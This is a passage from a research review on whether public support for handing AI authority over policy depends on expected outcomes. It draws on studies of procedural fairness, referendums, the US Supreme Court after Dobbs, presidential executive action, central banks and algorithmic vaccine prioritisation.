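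An AI's authority could face a similar vote. In the tax example, it would survive a majority vote against a government at 3 or 7. Against a government at 5, every voter would choose to abolish it, so it would lose even if abolition required unanimity. Barberà and Jackson also cite a stricter test by Koray, in which a rule must select itself when it is used to choose between itself and the alternatives. Only dictatorships pass this test if people's preferences are varied enough.

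Real institutions change less often than Riker's argument suggests. Grofman and Uhlaner (1985), in *Metapreferences and the Reasons for Stability in Social Choice*, explain part of this by proposing that people also have preferences about how a choice is made, such as whether the procedure is fair. In the example of the three blocs, if everyone minds AI rule enough to rank the AI last, the cycle ends and parliament beats both the AI and the board. Ordeshook, in *Constitutional stability*, replies to Riker differently, using Russell Hardin's idea that a constitution is a way of coordinating people rather than a contract between them. On this view, people may keep to a constitution they don't much like because everyone else does.

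Forecasts can also keep rules in place. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, suggests that attempts to weaken the filibuster in the US Senate often failed because senators thought they might need it themselves. Yet majorities sometimes break rules when the stakes are high. In January 1890, Democrats in the House of Representatives were blocking business by refusing to answer roll calls, so that too few members counted as present. Speaker Thomas Reed recorded them as present, although the House's rules did not provide for this. A majority upheld his decision, and the House wrote the practice into its rules two weeks later.

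### Telling a forecast from a preference about procedure

It is hard to measure how much m, s² and v each contribute to support, because people infer likely decisions from procedures. Take the voter at 4, who backs the AI against a government at 7 by a loss of 7 to 13. Suppose this voter learns that the AI's rules will be secret and turns against it. There are at least three possible explanations:

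- The voter objects to secrecy itself, and v has risen from 5 to 12, which brings the AI's total to 14.
- The voter suspects that ministers will secretly steer the AI to their own position, 7, which brings its total to 15.
- The voter expects more undetected mistakes, and s² has risen from 1 to 8, which brings the total to 14.

A pollster would see the same change of mind in each case and might report all three as a demand for transparency.

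Barberà and Jackson's proposed test of their theory has the same weakness. They suggest checking whether senators who usually vote for new legislation also oppose raising the number of votes needed to end a debate. Such senators may well oppose the change because they expect to win more often under the lower threshold, but they may also believe that majorities should rule.

People's own preferences affect their forecasts too. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices, such as how much of a stake to gamble or how many tokens to give to a stranger. Participants then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of the right answer. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's.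 Individuals also tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had. People with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate. In a second experiment, people showed a similar tendency when predicting other humans' choices.

If the same thing happens in politics, voters on both sides will think the AI is closer to their own position than it is. Suppose a voter at 10 places the AI at 7.5, halfway between its actual position of 5 and their own. This voter expects to lose 12.25 under the AI and 13 under the government at 7, and so backs the AI, although they would actually lose 31 under it. Voters may misjudge a government in the same way, but they can at least check its record. He and colleagues did not study political decisions, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

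In the model, changing either side's expected policy affects low-tax and high-tax voters differently, whereas changing s² or v shifts every voter's calculation by the same amount. A poll that records respondents' politics might therefore give some idea of which policies they expect, if v is unrelated to their politics. But it can't separate s² from v, because voters who think the AI is erratic give the same answers as voters who dislike machine rule. Even the inference about policy is uncertain, because the conservatives in Rasmussen's poll, who were keener on AI authority than liberals, may simply have minded AI rule less.

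An experiment could separate the terms by varying each one independently. Before mentioning AI, researchers would ask respondents which policy they preferred. To measure the effect of m, they would randomly assign the policies that the AI and the human government would adopt. For s², they would vary how far each one's past decisions had strayed from its announced policy. For v, they would vary who decides, whether the rules are public and whether a human has a veto, while stating that the policy and its reliability stay the same. After respondents read the descriptions, researchers would also need to ask what they expected, since some won't believe what they have read.

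The most informative comparison is between an AI and a human government that would adopt the same policy with the same reliability. In the model, anyone who prefers the humans in this case has a positive v. Researchers could measure v by keeping the AI's policy at the respondent's favourite and moving the government's policy further away until the respondent switches to the AI. A respondent whose v is 5 would switch at a distance of about 2.2 points, the square root of 5.

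The scenario would have to cover everything the AI will decide. If it gives only this year's tax rate, respondents will use the procedure to guess next year's. A fixed v may also be too simple. Grofman and Uhlaner warn that adding another term to the calculation isn't enough to represent preferences about procedure, because the way people reach a decision changes what the decision is to them. The same tax rise may feel like a different policy when a machine imposes it than when it follows a public debate. People may also mind AI rule more when its decisions go against them, in which case v depends on m. To find out, researchers would have to test whether a change in procedure matters more to respondents who dislike the stated policy than to those who like it.

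## Do people accept government decisions because of how they were made?

People want governments to decide things fairly, but when researchers vary the procedure and the decision separately, the decision usually has far more effect on what people are willing to accept. Varying the two separately is close to the test needed for the tax example. However, the researchers compared councils, referendums and expert officials, not AI, and asked people about a decision that somebody had already made, often one they had opposed.

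### Procedural fairness theory

According to *procedural fairness theory*, people are more willing to accept an authority's decision if they think the authority reached it fairly. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler wrote a classic book on the subject in 1988. The theory matters most for unwelcome decisions, because few people need persuading to accept a tax refund. Researchers have concentrated on three qualities of a procedure, according to Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. In a tax audit, they might look like this:

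- *Voice* is the chance to present one's opinions before the decision. The taxpayer can explain why a receipt is missing.
- *Consistency* is the absence of systematic bias. The inspector treats a minister's cousin like anyone else.
- *Dignity* is recognition as a respected member of society. The inspector is polite and doesn't assume that the taxpayer is a cheat.

Tyler later listed four items: voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthiness (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2024, *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system*). The first three resemble those above. Trustworthiness means that the authority cares about the people it deals with and takes their interests into account.

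Psychologists disagree about why fair treatment would make a bad result easier to accept. It may show people that the authority respects them, or reassure them that the authority can be trusted. It may also improve their chances of getting what they want. If this last reason is the main one, people's preference for fair procedures depends indirectly on what the authority decides.

Much of the evidence comes from studies of the police and the courts. Gulevich and colleagues summarise two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies and show that the fairer people think police officers and judges are, the more legitimate they consider these officials' actions, the more they agree with the officials' decisions and the more willing they are to cooperate in future. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice*, Tyler built these links into a model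 in which perceived fairness leads to long-term acceptance of authorities. On this view, a driver is more likely to accept a speeding fine if the officer listens and explains than if the officer sneers.

The pattern looks similar in politics. Gulevich and colleagues pooled 69 samples with 50,814 respondents and found a correlation of 0.43 between how fair people think political authorities are and how favourably they view those authorities. The correlation was higher for attitudes to institutions or the whole political system (0.51) than for attitudes to particular laws, plans and decisions (0.40). The overall correlation did not differ significantly between democracies and more authoritarian countries.

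All these correlations are between one opinion and another. Gulevich and colleagues included only studies that measured how fair people thought a procedure was, and left out experiments that changed the procedure without measuring perceived fairness. The correlations therefore don't show whether people would be more likely to accept a government's decisions if it changed the procedure.

### The Swedish experiments

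Few researchers had tested this when Esaiasson and colleagues reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness in 2009. Of those articles, 52 reported experiments with different procedures, and only three of the 52 measured whether people accepted the decision. The team then ran 27 experiments in Sweden that varied both the procedure and the outcome.

Eighteen were vignette experiments. In a typical one, participants read about a proposal to ban religious symbols, such as veils and crucifixes, from schools in their municipality, and said whether they supported it. They then learned who had made the decision, for example expert administrators or citizens in a referendum, and whether the ban had passed. Finally, they rated from 1 to 7 how fair the process was and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision".

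The other nine were field experiments with real money. The researchers gave 33 high school classes an average of about $290 each to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The pupils usually discussed the choice for about 20 minutes. Each class then decided by a randomly assigned procedure, such as a direct vote, a vote by representatives or a ruling by experts. In some classes the experimenters openly interfered by making the pupils vote again in favour of the option that had just lost.

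Esaiasson and colleagues distinguished four causal paths, labelled A to D. The table gives their estimates for two of the experiments, with all effects on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first, they asked 312 train and bus travellers in Gothenburg about the ban on religious symbols and compared a referendum with a decision by experts. In the second, an additional survey, they asked 1,001 adults from a random sample of the Swedish population about a local ban on begging, then a heated national issue, and compared a referendum with a decision by the elected council.

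| Path or total | Religious symbols | Begging |
|---|---|---|
| A: procedure affects perceived fairness | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| B: perceived fairness affects acceptance | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| C: outcome affects perceived fairness | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| D: outcome affects acceptance directly | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| **Total effect of procedure on acceptance** | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| **Total effect of outcome on acceptance** | 0.40 | 0.42 |

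A procedure affects acceptance mainly by changing how fair the process seems. The size of this indirect effect is roughly the procedure's effect on perceived fairness multiplied by the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance. The procedure also had a small direct effect, which was slightly negative in both cases. An outcome affects acceptance directly and also by changing how fair the process seems, with the indirect effect calculated the same way. In the begging survey, getting the preferred decision raised acceptance by about 2.5 points on the original seven-point scale. Holding a referendum raised it by less than 0.2 points, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

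Esaiasson and colleagues report that, across their 27 main experiments, a favourable outcome had about twice the total effect of the procedure, but their detailed results suggest a larger difference. The outcome's effect was more than two and a half times as large in 24 of the experiments, and the simple average effects were 0.33 for outcomes and 0.04 for procedures. Outcomes had a statistically significant effect in every experiment, while procedures did in seven. Fifteen of the comparisons involved a direct vote by the people concerned, which the researchers regard as probably the most effective procedure a democratic government has. Whether experts or elected representatives decided rarely made any difference.

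The classroom experiments make the result more credible but also suggest that hypothetical questions exaggerate it. In the two vignettes that described the same choice between charity and a party, getting one's way raised acceptance by 0.51 and 0.53. When classes had real money, the effect under the same procedures was between 0.16 and 0.26. Perhaps people overestimate how much they will resent losing, or perhaps it is easier to give way to classmates after hearing their arguments. The two vignettes had only 57 and 65 participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Procedures were no more important when the money was real, and their average effect in the classrooms was about 0.02.

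These numbers measure the gap in acceptance between winners and losers, not how many losers refuse to comply. Someone who would give a welcome decision the top score of 7 might give an unwelcome one between 4 and 5, which is still on the accepting side of the scale.

### Why a link with perceived fairness can mislead

Path C is the reason to be careful with the older evidence. People judge the fairness of a process partly by its outcome. In 25 of the 27 experiments, people who got the outcome they wanted rated the process as significantly fairer than people who went through the same process and did not.

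People who get the outcome they want may be more likely both to call the process fair and to accept the decision, and this alone can produce a correlation between perceived fairness and acceptance. Suppose a council introduces a congestion charge that 500 residents wanted and 500 opposed. Of the supporters, 80 per cent call the process fair and 90 per cent accept the decision. Of the opponents, 30 per cent call it fair and 40 per cent accept. Within each group, people's views of the process don't affect whether they accept the charge. Yet across both groups, 76 per cent of those who call the process fair accept the charge, compared with 51 per cent of those who call it unfair. A researcher who didn't ask which side people had been on might wrongly advise the council that better procedures would increase acceptance.

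Esaiasson and colleagues did take account of who had won, and perceived fairness was still associated with acceptance (path B) in every experiment. They assumed that perceived fairness causes acceptance, but acknowledged that this is probably too simple. People who have accepted a decision may then judge the process as fairer. Grimes (2006), in *Organizing consent*, offers better evidence on this point from repeated surveys of the same people during a large land-use dispute. Grimes concluded that judgements about fairness affect both trust in the authority and willingness to accept its decision.

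Even if perceived fairness has as much influence as path B suggests, a government can raise it only by changing the procedure and hoping that people notice and approve. In the begging survey, switching from a council decision to a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.12. A new procedure would have to raise it by about 0.89, nearly the full length of the scale, to make up for an unwelcome outcome through fairness alone.

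Doherty and Wolak found that people judge procedures reasonably impartially when they are clearly fair or clearly unfair, but rely on their policy preferences when the fairness is uncertain (reviewed in Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026, *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*). If this applies to AI, early judgements of its fairness could depend heavily on what it decides, since most people have no settled idea of what a fair procedure for an AI would be. Later experiments have tested this with algorithms.

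### Replications and counter-evidence

*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) reports two survey experiments on Norway's general population and reaches a conclusion similar to the Swedish one. Arnesen varied whether people had influence over a decision and whether it went their way. Those who got what they wanted found the decision much more acceptable, but having influence generally made no difference. Arnesen took this as support for the idea that citizens prefer a "stealth democracy", in which they are involved as little as possible. The result doesn't require that interpretation, since people may care little about influencing one decision and still insist on being able to vote out whoever makes it.

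How much people care about the issue also seems to matter. In an earlier study in Switzerland and the United States, Earle and Siegrist found that giving the public a say improved reactions to decisions about medical X-rays, which respondents considered unimportant. It made no difference for issues they considered important, such as genetically engineered food in Switzerland.

Other researchers are more optimistic about procedures. Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome*, argue that researchers should compare losers under a participatory process with losers under ordinary representative government, not with winners, because losers will nearly always be less happy than winners. In all 12 of their experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden, with 5,352 participants, people considered the participatory process fairer, even when they disliked the result. Some of the issues were divisive.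 The first experiment used a film about a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in the viewer's own municipality.

Kim and colleagues found a similar result in South Korea. They told 2,083 adults about a local authority's decision to build a park or merge schools, and said either that the authority had consulted a citizens' forum or that the public had taken no part. Both supporters and opponents of the policy rated the process more legitimate when there had been a forum. The effect was larger among people who distrusted political elites and minimal among those who did not. Some supporters of AI authority also seem to be fed up with politicians, so a citizens' forum might satisfy part of the demand for AI authority.

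Both results are consistent with the Swedish experiments. Werner and Marien measured how fair people thought the process was, and Kim and colleagues combined ratings of how legitimate, fair and appropriate it was. Both studies therefore support path A, which Esaiasson and colleagues also found in most of their experiments. People on the losing side can agree that a forum was fairer than a closed meeting and still be just as unwilling to accept a refugee centre.

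*Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, a Portuguese experiment by Magalhães and Abril, found larger effects of procedure. It used the Swedish design but measured support for the mayor who made the decision. The 939 participants, recruited mainly through social networks, read that the mayor had chosen to improve disabled access to municipal buildings instead of restoring neglected heritage sites. Fair procedures had about twice as much effect on satisfaction with the mayor's office as a favourable outcome did, whether the researchers varied voice, neutrality or transparency. People may consider how a decision was made when they judge the politician, even if they judge the policy itself by its content.

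The scenario probably contributed to the difference. Both of the mayor's options were good causes, so people lost little if the mayor chose the one they didn't prefer. The unfair procedures were also plainly bad: in one version the mayor consulted only local leaders from the mayor's own party, and in another the mayor released the relevant documents only afterwards and on request. Most of the Swedish comparisons were between procedures that a reasonable person could defend.

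The most direct counter-evidence on acceptance is *Governance Reforms and Public Acceptance of Regulatory Decisions*, by Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues. They surveyed 9,022 people in six EU countries in June 2020 about how the EU should authorise pesticides. Respondents first compared packages of decision-making rules in a conjoint experiment, then said whether farmers should be allowed to use glyphosate, a controversial weedkiller. Finally, the researchers showed them a package they had rated highly and asked whether they would accept a glyphosate decision they disagreed with if it were made under those rules. Support for the rules made people substantially more willing to accept the decision.

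This could be reconciled with the Swedish findings if people disagree about which procedure is best. Suppose half of a population prefers referendums and half prefers experts, and everyone's acceptance is 0.2 higher when a decision comes from their preferred source. Replacing experts with a referendum would raise acceptance by 0.2 in one half and lower it by 0.2 in the other. The average effect would be zero, even though procedure mattered to everyone. Esaiasson and colleagues reported such averages across people, whereas Zeitlin and colleagues matched each person with a procedure they liked.

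A study of 1,855 Norwegians, *Does multilevel government increase legitimacy*, supports this explanation. Participants' willingness to accept the closure of a local school or college depended on which level of government they thought should have power. Those who preferred decentralisation were more supportive of decisions by local and regional government, and of national decisions when lower levels had taken part.

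The pesticide experiment has its own complications. The reform packages included rules on whose scientific evidence regulators should use and whether they should consider social and economic effects. These rules influence which products get approved, so an opponent of pesticides might favour a package because it seems likely to lead to more bans. One contrary decision on glyphosate would not necessarily change that expectation. Respondents who had just endorsed a procedure may also have accepted its result to appear consistent.

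How governments treat the losing side may affect acceptance of a decision more than who formally makes it. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017, *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*) found that citizens rewarded politicians for being responsive if they believed the politicians had paid attention to their views. *To justify or excuse*, a meta-analysis of 54 samples, found that explanations help more after unfavourable outcomes than after favourable ones.

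No meta-analysis has yet settled how much changing the procedure affects whether people accept policy decisions. The meta-analysis by Gulevich and colleagues covers perceived fairness. Remcho's *Determinants of Citizens' Acceptance of Salient Policy Decisions* describes a larger project that starts from more than 20,000 articles, but the project estimates the effects of personal characteristics, the personal relevance of decisions, and polarisation, not the effect of procedure.

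### How far the findings reach

The Swedish experiments each concerned a single decision. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that fair procedures might build trust in authorities over many years, even if they do little for any one policy. The higher correlation that Gulevich and colleagues found for institutions is consistent with this, as is the Portuguese result, but neither study followed people over time. A government that abandoned fair procedures could therefore lose trust later, even if those procedures had brought it little immediate benefit.

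The findings also apply to public policies more than to decisions about individuals. The psychologists Leung, Tong and Lind point out that most research on procedural fairness deals with individual cases, and that procedures may matter less when people react collectively to something like a tax rise. An AI that assessed each person's tax bill would be more like a police officer or judge, so people might be much more willing to accept its decisions if they could state their case and were treated with dignity. An AI that set tax rates would be more like the councils in the Swedish scenarios, whose decisions most people judged mainly by the result.

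The narrow range of procedures studied is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in AI authority. Nearly all the comparisons were between arrangements that democracies already use. Voters can replace a council at the next election, and elected politicians can overrule expert administrators or change the law they apply. Swedes who did not mind whether a council or a referendum decided about begging might mind very much if neither had any power over the matter.

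Two of the Swedish comparisons used a lottery instead of an election to select the representatives. This had no significant effect on acceptance, but the people selected were still fellow citizens or classmates. The procedure had its largest effect in any of the classroom experiments when the experimenters forced classes to vote again (0.14, compared with 0.25 for the outcome). This result comes from a single experiment with 210 pupils, but it fits the finding that people recognise flagrant unfairness even when it might benefit them. None of the experiments tested a decision-maker that voters could neither remove nor overrule, so they cannot show how people would react to losing democratic control.

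## Do people support courts, referendums and central banks for their expected results?

Expected results explain a good part of people's support for referendums, courts and powerful presidents, but many people also have steadier views about who should decide. These cases resemble endorsing an AI more than the Swedish experiments do, because people judge who should hold a power, usually before they know how it will be used.

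### Referendums

*If I'll win it, I want it* (Werner, 2019) reports a July 2017 survey of 1,289 Dutch adults. Sixty per cent favoured binding referendums on important national decisions. Werner also asked whether they wanted one on each of ten specific proposals, such as higher taxes on high incomes or a ban on cars in their town centre. Respondents then said whether they agreed with each proposal and whether they thought most people shared their opinion.

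In Werner's study, about 65 per cent of people wanted a referendum on at least one proposal and opposed one on at least one other. Another 20 per cent never opposed a referendum, and 16 per cent never wanted one. The same person was more likely to want a referendum on a proposal they agreed with, and also on one where they thought they were in the majority. Werner compared answers from the same person, so differences between people, such as age or trust in politicians, can't explain this. Adding agreement with the proposal and belief in being in the majority to Werner's model raised the share of variation it explained from 17 to 25 per cent.

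Some people may support referendums on some issues but not others for reasons unrelated to winning. A voter might think that a yes-or-no question suits abortion but not pensions. Harms and Landwehr (2017), in *Preferences for direct democracy*, found evidence of this in Germany. They randomly assigned about 2,900 people to one of four issues and asked who should decide it: voters in a referendum, parliament, an expert commission or a meeting of the groups affected. Regardless of their general view of referendums, people were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose one for assisted suicide or immigration than for renewable energy.

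Months earlier, the same Germans had said how much they agreed that their country should hold more referendums. Those who fully agreed were about 48 percentage points more likely to choose a referendum on their assigned issue than those who fully disagreed. People who expected a clear majority on their side were about 25 points more likely to choose a referendum than people who expected one against them, a gap about half as large.

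The 25-point estimate is less reliable than it looks, because only 1 to 6 per cent of respondents on each issue expected a clear majority against them. It mostly compares expected winners with people who had no firm opinion or foresaw no clear majority. When Harms and Landwehr estimated the effects of expecting to win and expecting to lose separately, expecting to lose did not significantly reduce support for a referendum overall, though it did on immigration. Respondents' expectations also made no clear difference on taxation or energy.

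Many of the forecasts were wrong. On immigration, about three quarters of the people who expected a clear majority on their side opposed admitting refugees, but the survey found no majority against admission. These opponents were about 56 points more likely to want a referendum than supporters of admission who also expected to win, though there were very few such supporters. Since both groups expected to win, the forecast alone can't explain the difference.

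Werner suggests this is because people who want change can gain from a vote, while people who are happy with current policy can only lose. Germany was already admitting refugees, so supporters of admission had little to gain. But in Werner's own data, Dutch people who wanted more immigration were less keen on a referendum about it, even though they wanted policy to change. Werner's explanation is that people who like referendums in general tend to oppose immigration.

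Neither study changed people's forecasts experimentally, so people may have wanted a referendum first and then convinced themselves they would win it. *Cue-taking, populist attitudes, and support for holding a referendum* describes experiments in Austria and Germany that varied what people were told about the views of parties, experts and the public. Support for a referendum depended mainly on people's own opinion of the policy and on their preferred party's position. The public's views mattered much less, which suggests that people want a vote on policies they like without carefully calculating whether they will win. The results were similar for populist voters, who might be expected to favour referendums on principle.

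Brummel (2020), in *‘You Can’t Always Get What You Want’*, found that losing a referendum reduced people's support for referendums in nearly all cases, but found little sign that winning increased it.

### The US Supreme Court after *Dobbs*

The US Supreme Court was long the standard example of an institution that people support whatever it decides. Its judges serve for life and can overrule elected politicians. Researchers measure its perceived legitimacy by asking people whether they would limit its powers, or even "do away with" it, if it made many decisions that people disagreed with. Davis and Hitt (2026) note in *Supremely Polarizing* that even *Bush v. Gore*, the ruling that settled the 2000 presidential election, did little damage to how people saw the Court's role.

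The political scientist James Gibson attributes this loyalty partly to symbols such as the judges' robes and the Court's majestic building, which make the Court seem removed from ordinary politics. According to Gibson, almost everyone also had a reason to stay loyal because both sides won regularly, with liberals winning nearly half the time before 2020. He told WashU (2022), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, that the problem is sustained losing rather than losing by itself.

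In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson*. In a survey by Gibson the following month, 62 per cent of respondents disapproved of the ruling, and support for abolishing the Court had risen by 7 points to 19 per cent. *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (Gibson 2024) reports that the share of Americans who gave no supportive answer to any of three questions about the Court rose from about 30 per cent before *Dobbs* to the low 40s afterwards. A new survey in February 2023 found no statistically significant recovery in overall support.

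Gibson's 2022 survey also came close to testing content-dependence directly, by describing different future rulings from the same Court. Among people who opposed *Dobbs*, 64 per cent said the Court should be abolished if it outlawed abortion in all circumstances. Among people who supported *Dobbs*, only 28 per cent said it should be abolished if it restored abortion rights. The first ruling is more extreme, since it would go far beyond *Dobbs*, while the second would return to the law of a few months earlier. Even so, many people were prepared to abolish the Court over a single decision.

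Later data show that the damage lasted and was mostly among Democrats. Davis and Hitt combined surveys from 2012 to 2024, including a panel they surveyed six times between May 2022 and April 2024. Democrats and Republicans rated the Court's legitimacy similarly until 2016. By September 2020 Democrats were 0.11 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average was another 0.13 lower in May 2022, after a draft of the *Dobbs* ruling leaked, and fell by a further 0.07 once the Court issued the ruling. It was still low in December 2024.

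In the two years after *Dobbs*, about three quarters of the panel's Republicans, like its Democrats, became less supportive of the Court, mostly by modest amounts. If support simply followed results, Republican support should have risen, because the decision gave conservatives one of their most important victories.

Researchers disagree about when the parties divided over the Supreme Court. *Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?*, a study led by Matthew Levendusky, used eight waves of panel data and 18 national surveys. Levendusky told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that there was "no real evidence" of polarisation before 2022, which would make *Dobbs* the turning point. Davis and Hitt think that Democrats' losses accumulated through the contested appointments of three conservative judges as well as the Court's rulings. Their evidence of an earlier gap comes from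 a single 2020 survey by a different project, so it is weaker than their evidence of changes within their own panel.

Davis and Hitt also disagree with Gibson about whether party affects support for the Court. Gibson found no link between the two in 2022 or 2023 after accounting for other attitudes, including approval of the Court's performance. Davis and Hitt object that party shapes those attitudes, so comparing a Democrat and a Republican who disapprove of the Court equally leaves out the fact that Democrats are much more likely to disapprove. They estimate that nearly three quarters of the party gap in legitimacy arises through attitudes such as disapproval and cynicism about the judges' motives. Their objection seems right if the question is whether people on the losing side have withdrawn support.

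It is harder to say whether Democrats were reacting to the results or to the procedure. The Court overturned an almost fifty-year-old precedent, and some judges in the majority seemed to have gone back on what they said at their confirmation hearings. Senate Republicans had refused to consider Barack Obama's nominee in an election year and then confirmed Amy Coney Barrett just before the next presidential election. A Democrat could object to all of this and still accept a conservative ruling from a Court they considered fairly appointed. But Republicans could see the same events and did not react to *Dobbs* in the same way.

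Commitment to democratic values might eventually restore the Court's legitimacy. Gibson found that support for the Court in 2023 was closely linked to people's attitudes to the rule of law, tolerance of other views and individual liberty, and much less to their reactions to *Dobbs*. If these values do rebuild support, they do so slowly, because Democrats' support had not recovered two and a half years after the ruling. The values may also depend on results. Davis and Hitt found that Democrats had become less committed to the rule of law than Republicans, and that the effect of this commitment on people's acceptance of rulings depended on whether their own group benefited.

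Feeling powerless may be part of why disappointment with the Supreme Court weakens people's loyalty to it. In *Partisan sorting, fatalism, and Supreme Court legitimacy* (2025), Davis and Hitt report that people who were pessimistic about the Court's direction and felt unable to influence it tended to see the Court as less legitimate. But they think the Court probably has enough support left to avoid major reform.

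Approval of the US Supreme Court's work can change much faster than its legitimacy does. In a 2026 Marquette Law School Poll, 74 per cent of Republicans and 22 per cent of Democrats approved of how the Court was doing its job. Republican approval had been 84 per cent in February 2025. Approval ratings track satisfaction with recent decisions, so they don't measure how many people would still want the Court to have its powers if it ruled against them.

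### Presidents who act alone

American presidents can make some policies by executive order, without a vote in Congress. Two pairs of political scientists have studied whether the public objects to this, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Christenson and Kriner (2016) summarise experiments, mostly about Barack Obama, in *When it comes to executive actions, Americans' partisan and policy preferences trump constitutional concerns*. In one, they told some respondents that Obama was trying to cap student loan payments through legislation and others that he was doing so by acting alone. Support was 73 per cent for legislation and 71 per cent for acting alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Neither Democrats, Republicans nor people with student debt cared about the method. An experiment on immigration gave the same result.

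Christenson and Kriner mentioned Obama's use of executive power, then asked people about bypassing Congress in general. Democrats were strongly in favour and Republicans almost uniformly against. Telling people that Congress was gridlocked affected only independents' answers.

Reeves and Rogowski (2018), in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, ran three experiments with about 1,700 adults. Respondents read about presidential candidates, with no party given, who promised either to work with Congress or to act alone. They rated candidates who would act alone less favourably, and the difference was largest among people who agreed with the candidate's policy. Their earlier article, *Unilateral Powers, Public Opinion, and the Presidency*, found that support for unilateral powers was low and stable, and that it depended partly on approval of the current president and partly on beliefs about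 the rule of law.

| | Christenson and Kriner | Reeves and Rogowski |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Usually Obama | Unknown candidates without a party |
| What people judge | Support for the president's efforts | The candidate |
| Choice of issues | Policies Obama actually pursued | Policies assigned to the candidates |
| Effect of acting alone | None detected | Less favourable ratings |

The most obvious reason for the difference is that most Americans already had strong feelings about Obama, which a detail about method was unlikely to change. People judging an unknown candidate had little else to go on. Reeves and Rogowski removed the party labels to stop feelings about real politicians from affecting the results. This makes a procedural preference easier to detect but may exaggerate how much it matters in real politics, where people nearly always know the president's party.

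Reeves and Rogowski suggest another explanation, which is that presidents avoid acting alone when they expect a public backlash, so researchers can observe only the cases that people mind least. This may explain why Christenson and Kriner, who asked about policies that Obama had chosen to pursue, found so little effect.

Legislation and executive orders also differ in what people can expect to get from them. In 2014, a supporter of Obama's loan plan might have doubted that Congress would pass it. An executive order had a better chance of putting the plan into effect, which could have cancelled out any dislike of the method. But executive orders are less durable. Reeves and Rogowski cite research showing that later presidents or orders changed or revoked about half of those issued between 1937 and 2015. They acknowledge that supporters of a policy may prefer legislation for this reason. If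 so, some of the penalty for using an executive order reflects an expectation that the policy won't last, rather than a principled objection.

Some later work supports the view that principles matter. *The Contextual Determinants of Support for Unilateral Action*, by Reeves, Rogowski and colleagues, draws on more than 7,500 responses to experiments that varied the president, policy and justification. It concludes that people's views on unilateral power are deeply held. But *By All Means* found that people were more willing to let presidents use their powers when the president's goals matched public opinion. This effect hardly varied with respondents' party or ideology. People may therefore care whether a policy has majority support as well as whether they like it themselves.

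### Central banks

An independent central bank sets interest rates without taking instructions from the government. It resembles an AI with authority over policy more closely than a referendum does, because its unelected specialists make binding decisions for everyone. Voters who support independence may believe that politicians should never control interest rates, or they may just distrust the politicians now in office.

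If the second reason is common, many voters should switch sides on central bank independence after an election, as they did on the AI in the tax example, though total support might not change. To test this, researchers would need to question the same people before and after a change of government. They would also need to ask who should set interest rates, because someone angry about current rates may still not want ministers to choose them.

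The studies of courts and presidents don't show how large such a shift would be. Obama's supporters backed his right to bypass Congress, so voters might also accept a president they like controlling the central bank. But interest rates divide borrowers from savers within each party, and voters may find it harder to predict who will gain than with abortion. In Germany, expecting to be in the majority had no clear effect on support for referendums about tax and energy, which suggests that expectations matter less on complicated subjects. An experiment on handing interest rates to an AI, described later, tests some of these possibilities.

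### How much support is left without the expected results?

No single percentage describes how much support for human institutions depends on results. In the German study, people's general attitude to referendums had roughly twice the effect of their forecast of the result. In the Dutch study, policy preferences and people's belief that they were in the majority accounted for about a third of the variation that Werner could explain. After *Dobbs*, about a third of the ruling's opponents would not have endorsed abolishing the Court even if it had banned abortion completely. For Obama's student loan plan, the method made no detectable difference.

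These comparisons may overstate how much support is independent of results. Harms and Landwehr point out that people may like referendums in general because they expect to win most of them. Such people would look like principled supporters in any study that changed only one issue. Similarly, long-standing supporters of the Supreme Court might have been people who had not yet seen enough rulings go against them to stop supporting it.

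Support seems to depend less on results when each side wins some of the time, as both sides did at the Supreme Court for decades. The same seems true when people don't associate the decision-maker with a party, can't easily predict who will benefit, or are already strongly committed to the rule of law. An AI that had never governed would probably meet only some of these conditions. Voters might not know which side it favoured, so their early support could appear not to depend on results, but they would not yet have both won and lost under it. If its decisions then began to favour one side, the evidence from referendums and the Supreme Court suggests that the losers would withdraw more support than the winners would add.

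## Does an algorithm seem more legitimate when it decides what people want?

In most experiments, people rate an algorithm or its decision as more legitimate or fairer when they like the result, much as they do with human decision-makers. But an openly discriminatory method can make even a welcome decision seem illegitimate, and people who are keen to act on an AI's finding don't necessarily trust the AI more. Most of the evidence comes from small decisions about individuals, not from laws.

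### One algorithm, two verdicts

The experiment that comes closest to testing whether support for an algorithm depends on what it decides took place in Germany in spring 2021, when there was not yet enough COVID-19 vaccine for everyone. Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, presented 1,602 adults with a plan for who should get the vaccine first. Some read that an algorithm had drawn up the plan, and others read that it came from STIKO, the expert commission that recommends vaccination priorities in Germany. The plan put either teachers or prisoners first.

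Respondents had already rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how they would feel about giving priority to various groups. Teachers averaged 4.3 and prisoners 2.1. The plan that favoured prisoners scored 0.66 points lower for legitimacy than the other plan, at about 2.7 compared with 3.3. Most respondents had nothing to gain from either plan, so the difference mainly reflects their views about who deserved the vaccine rather than self-interest.

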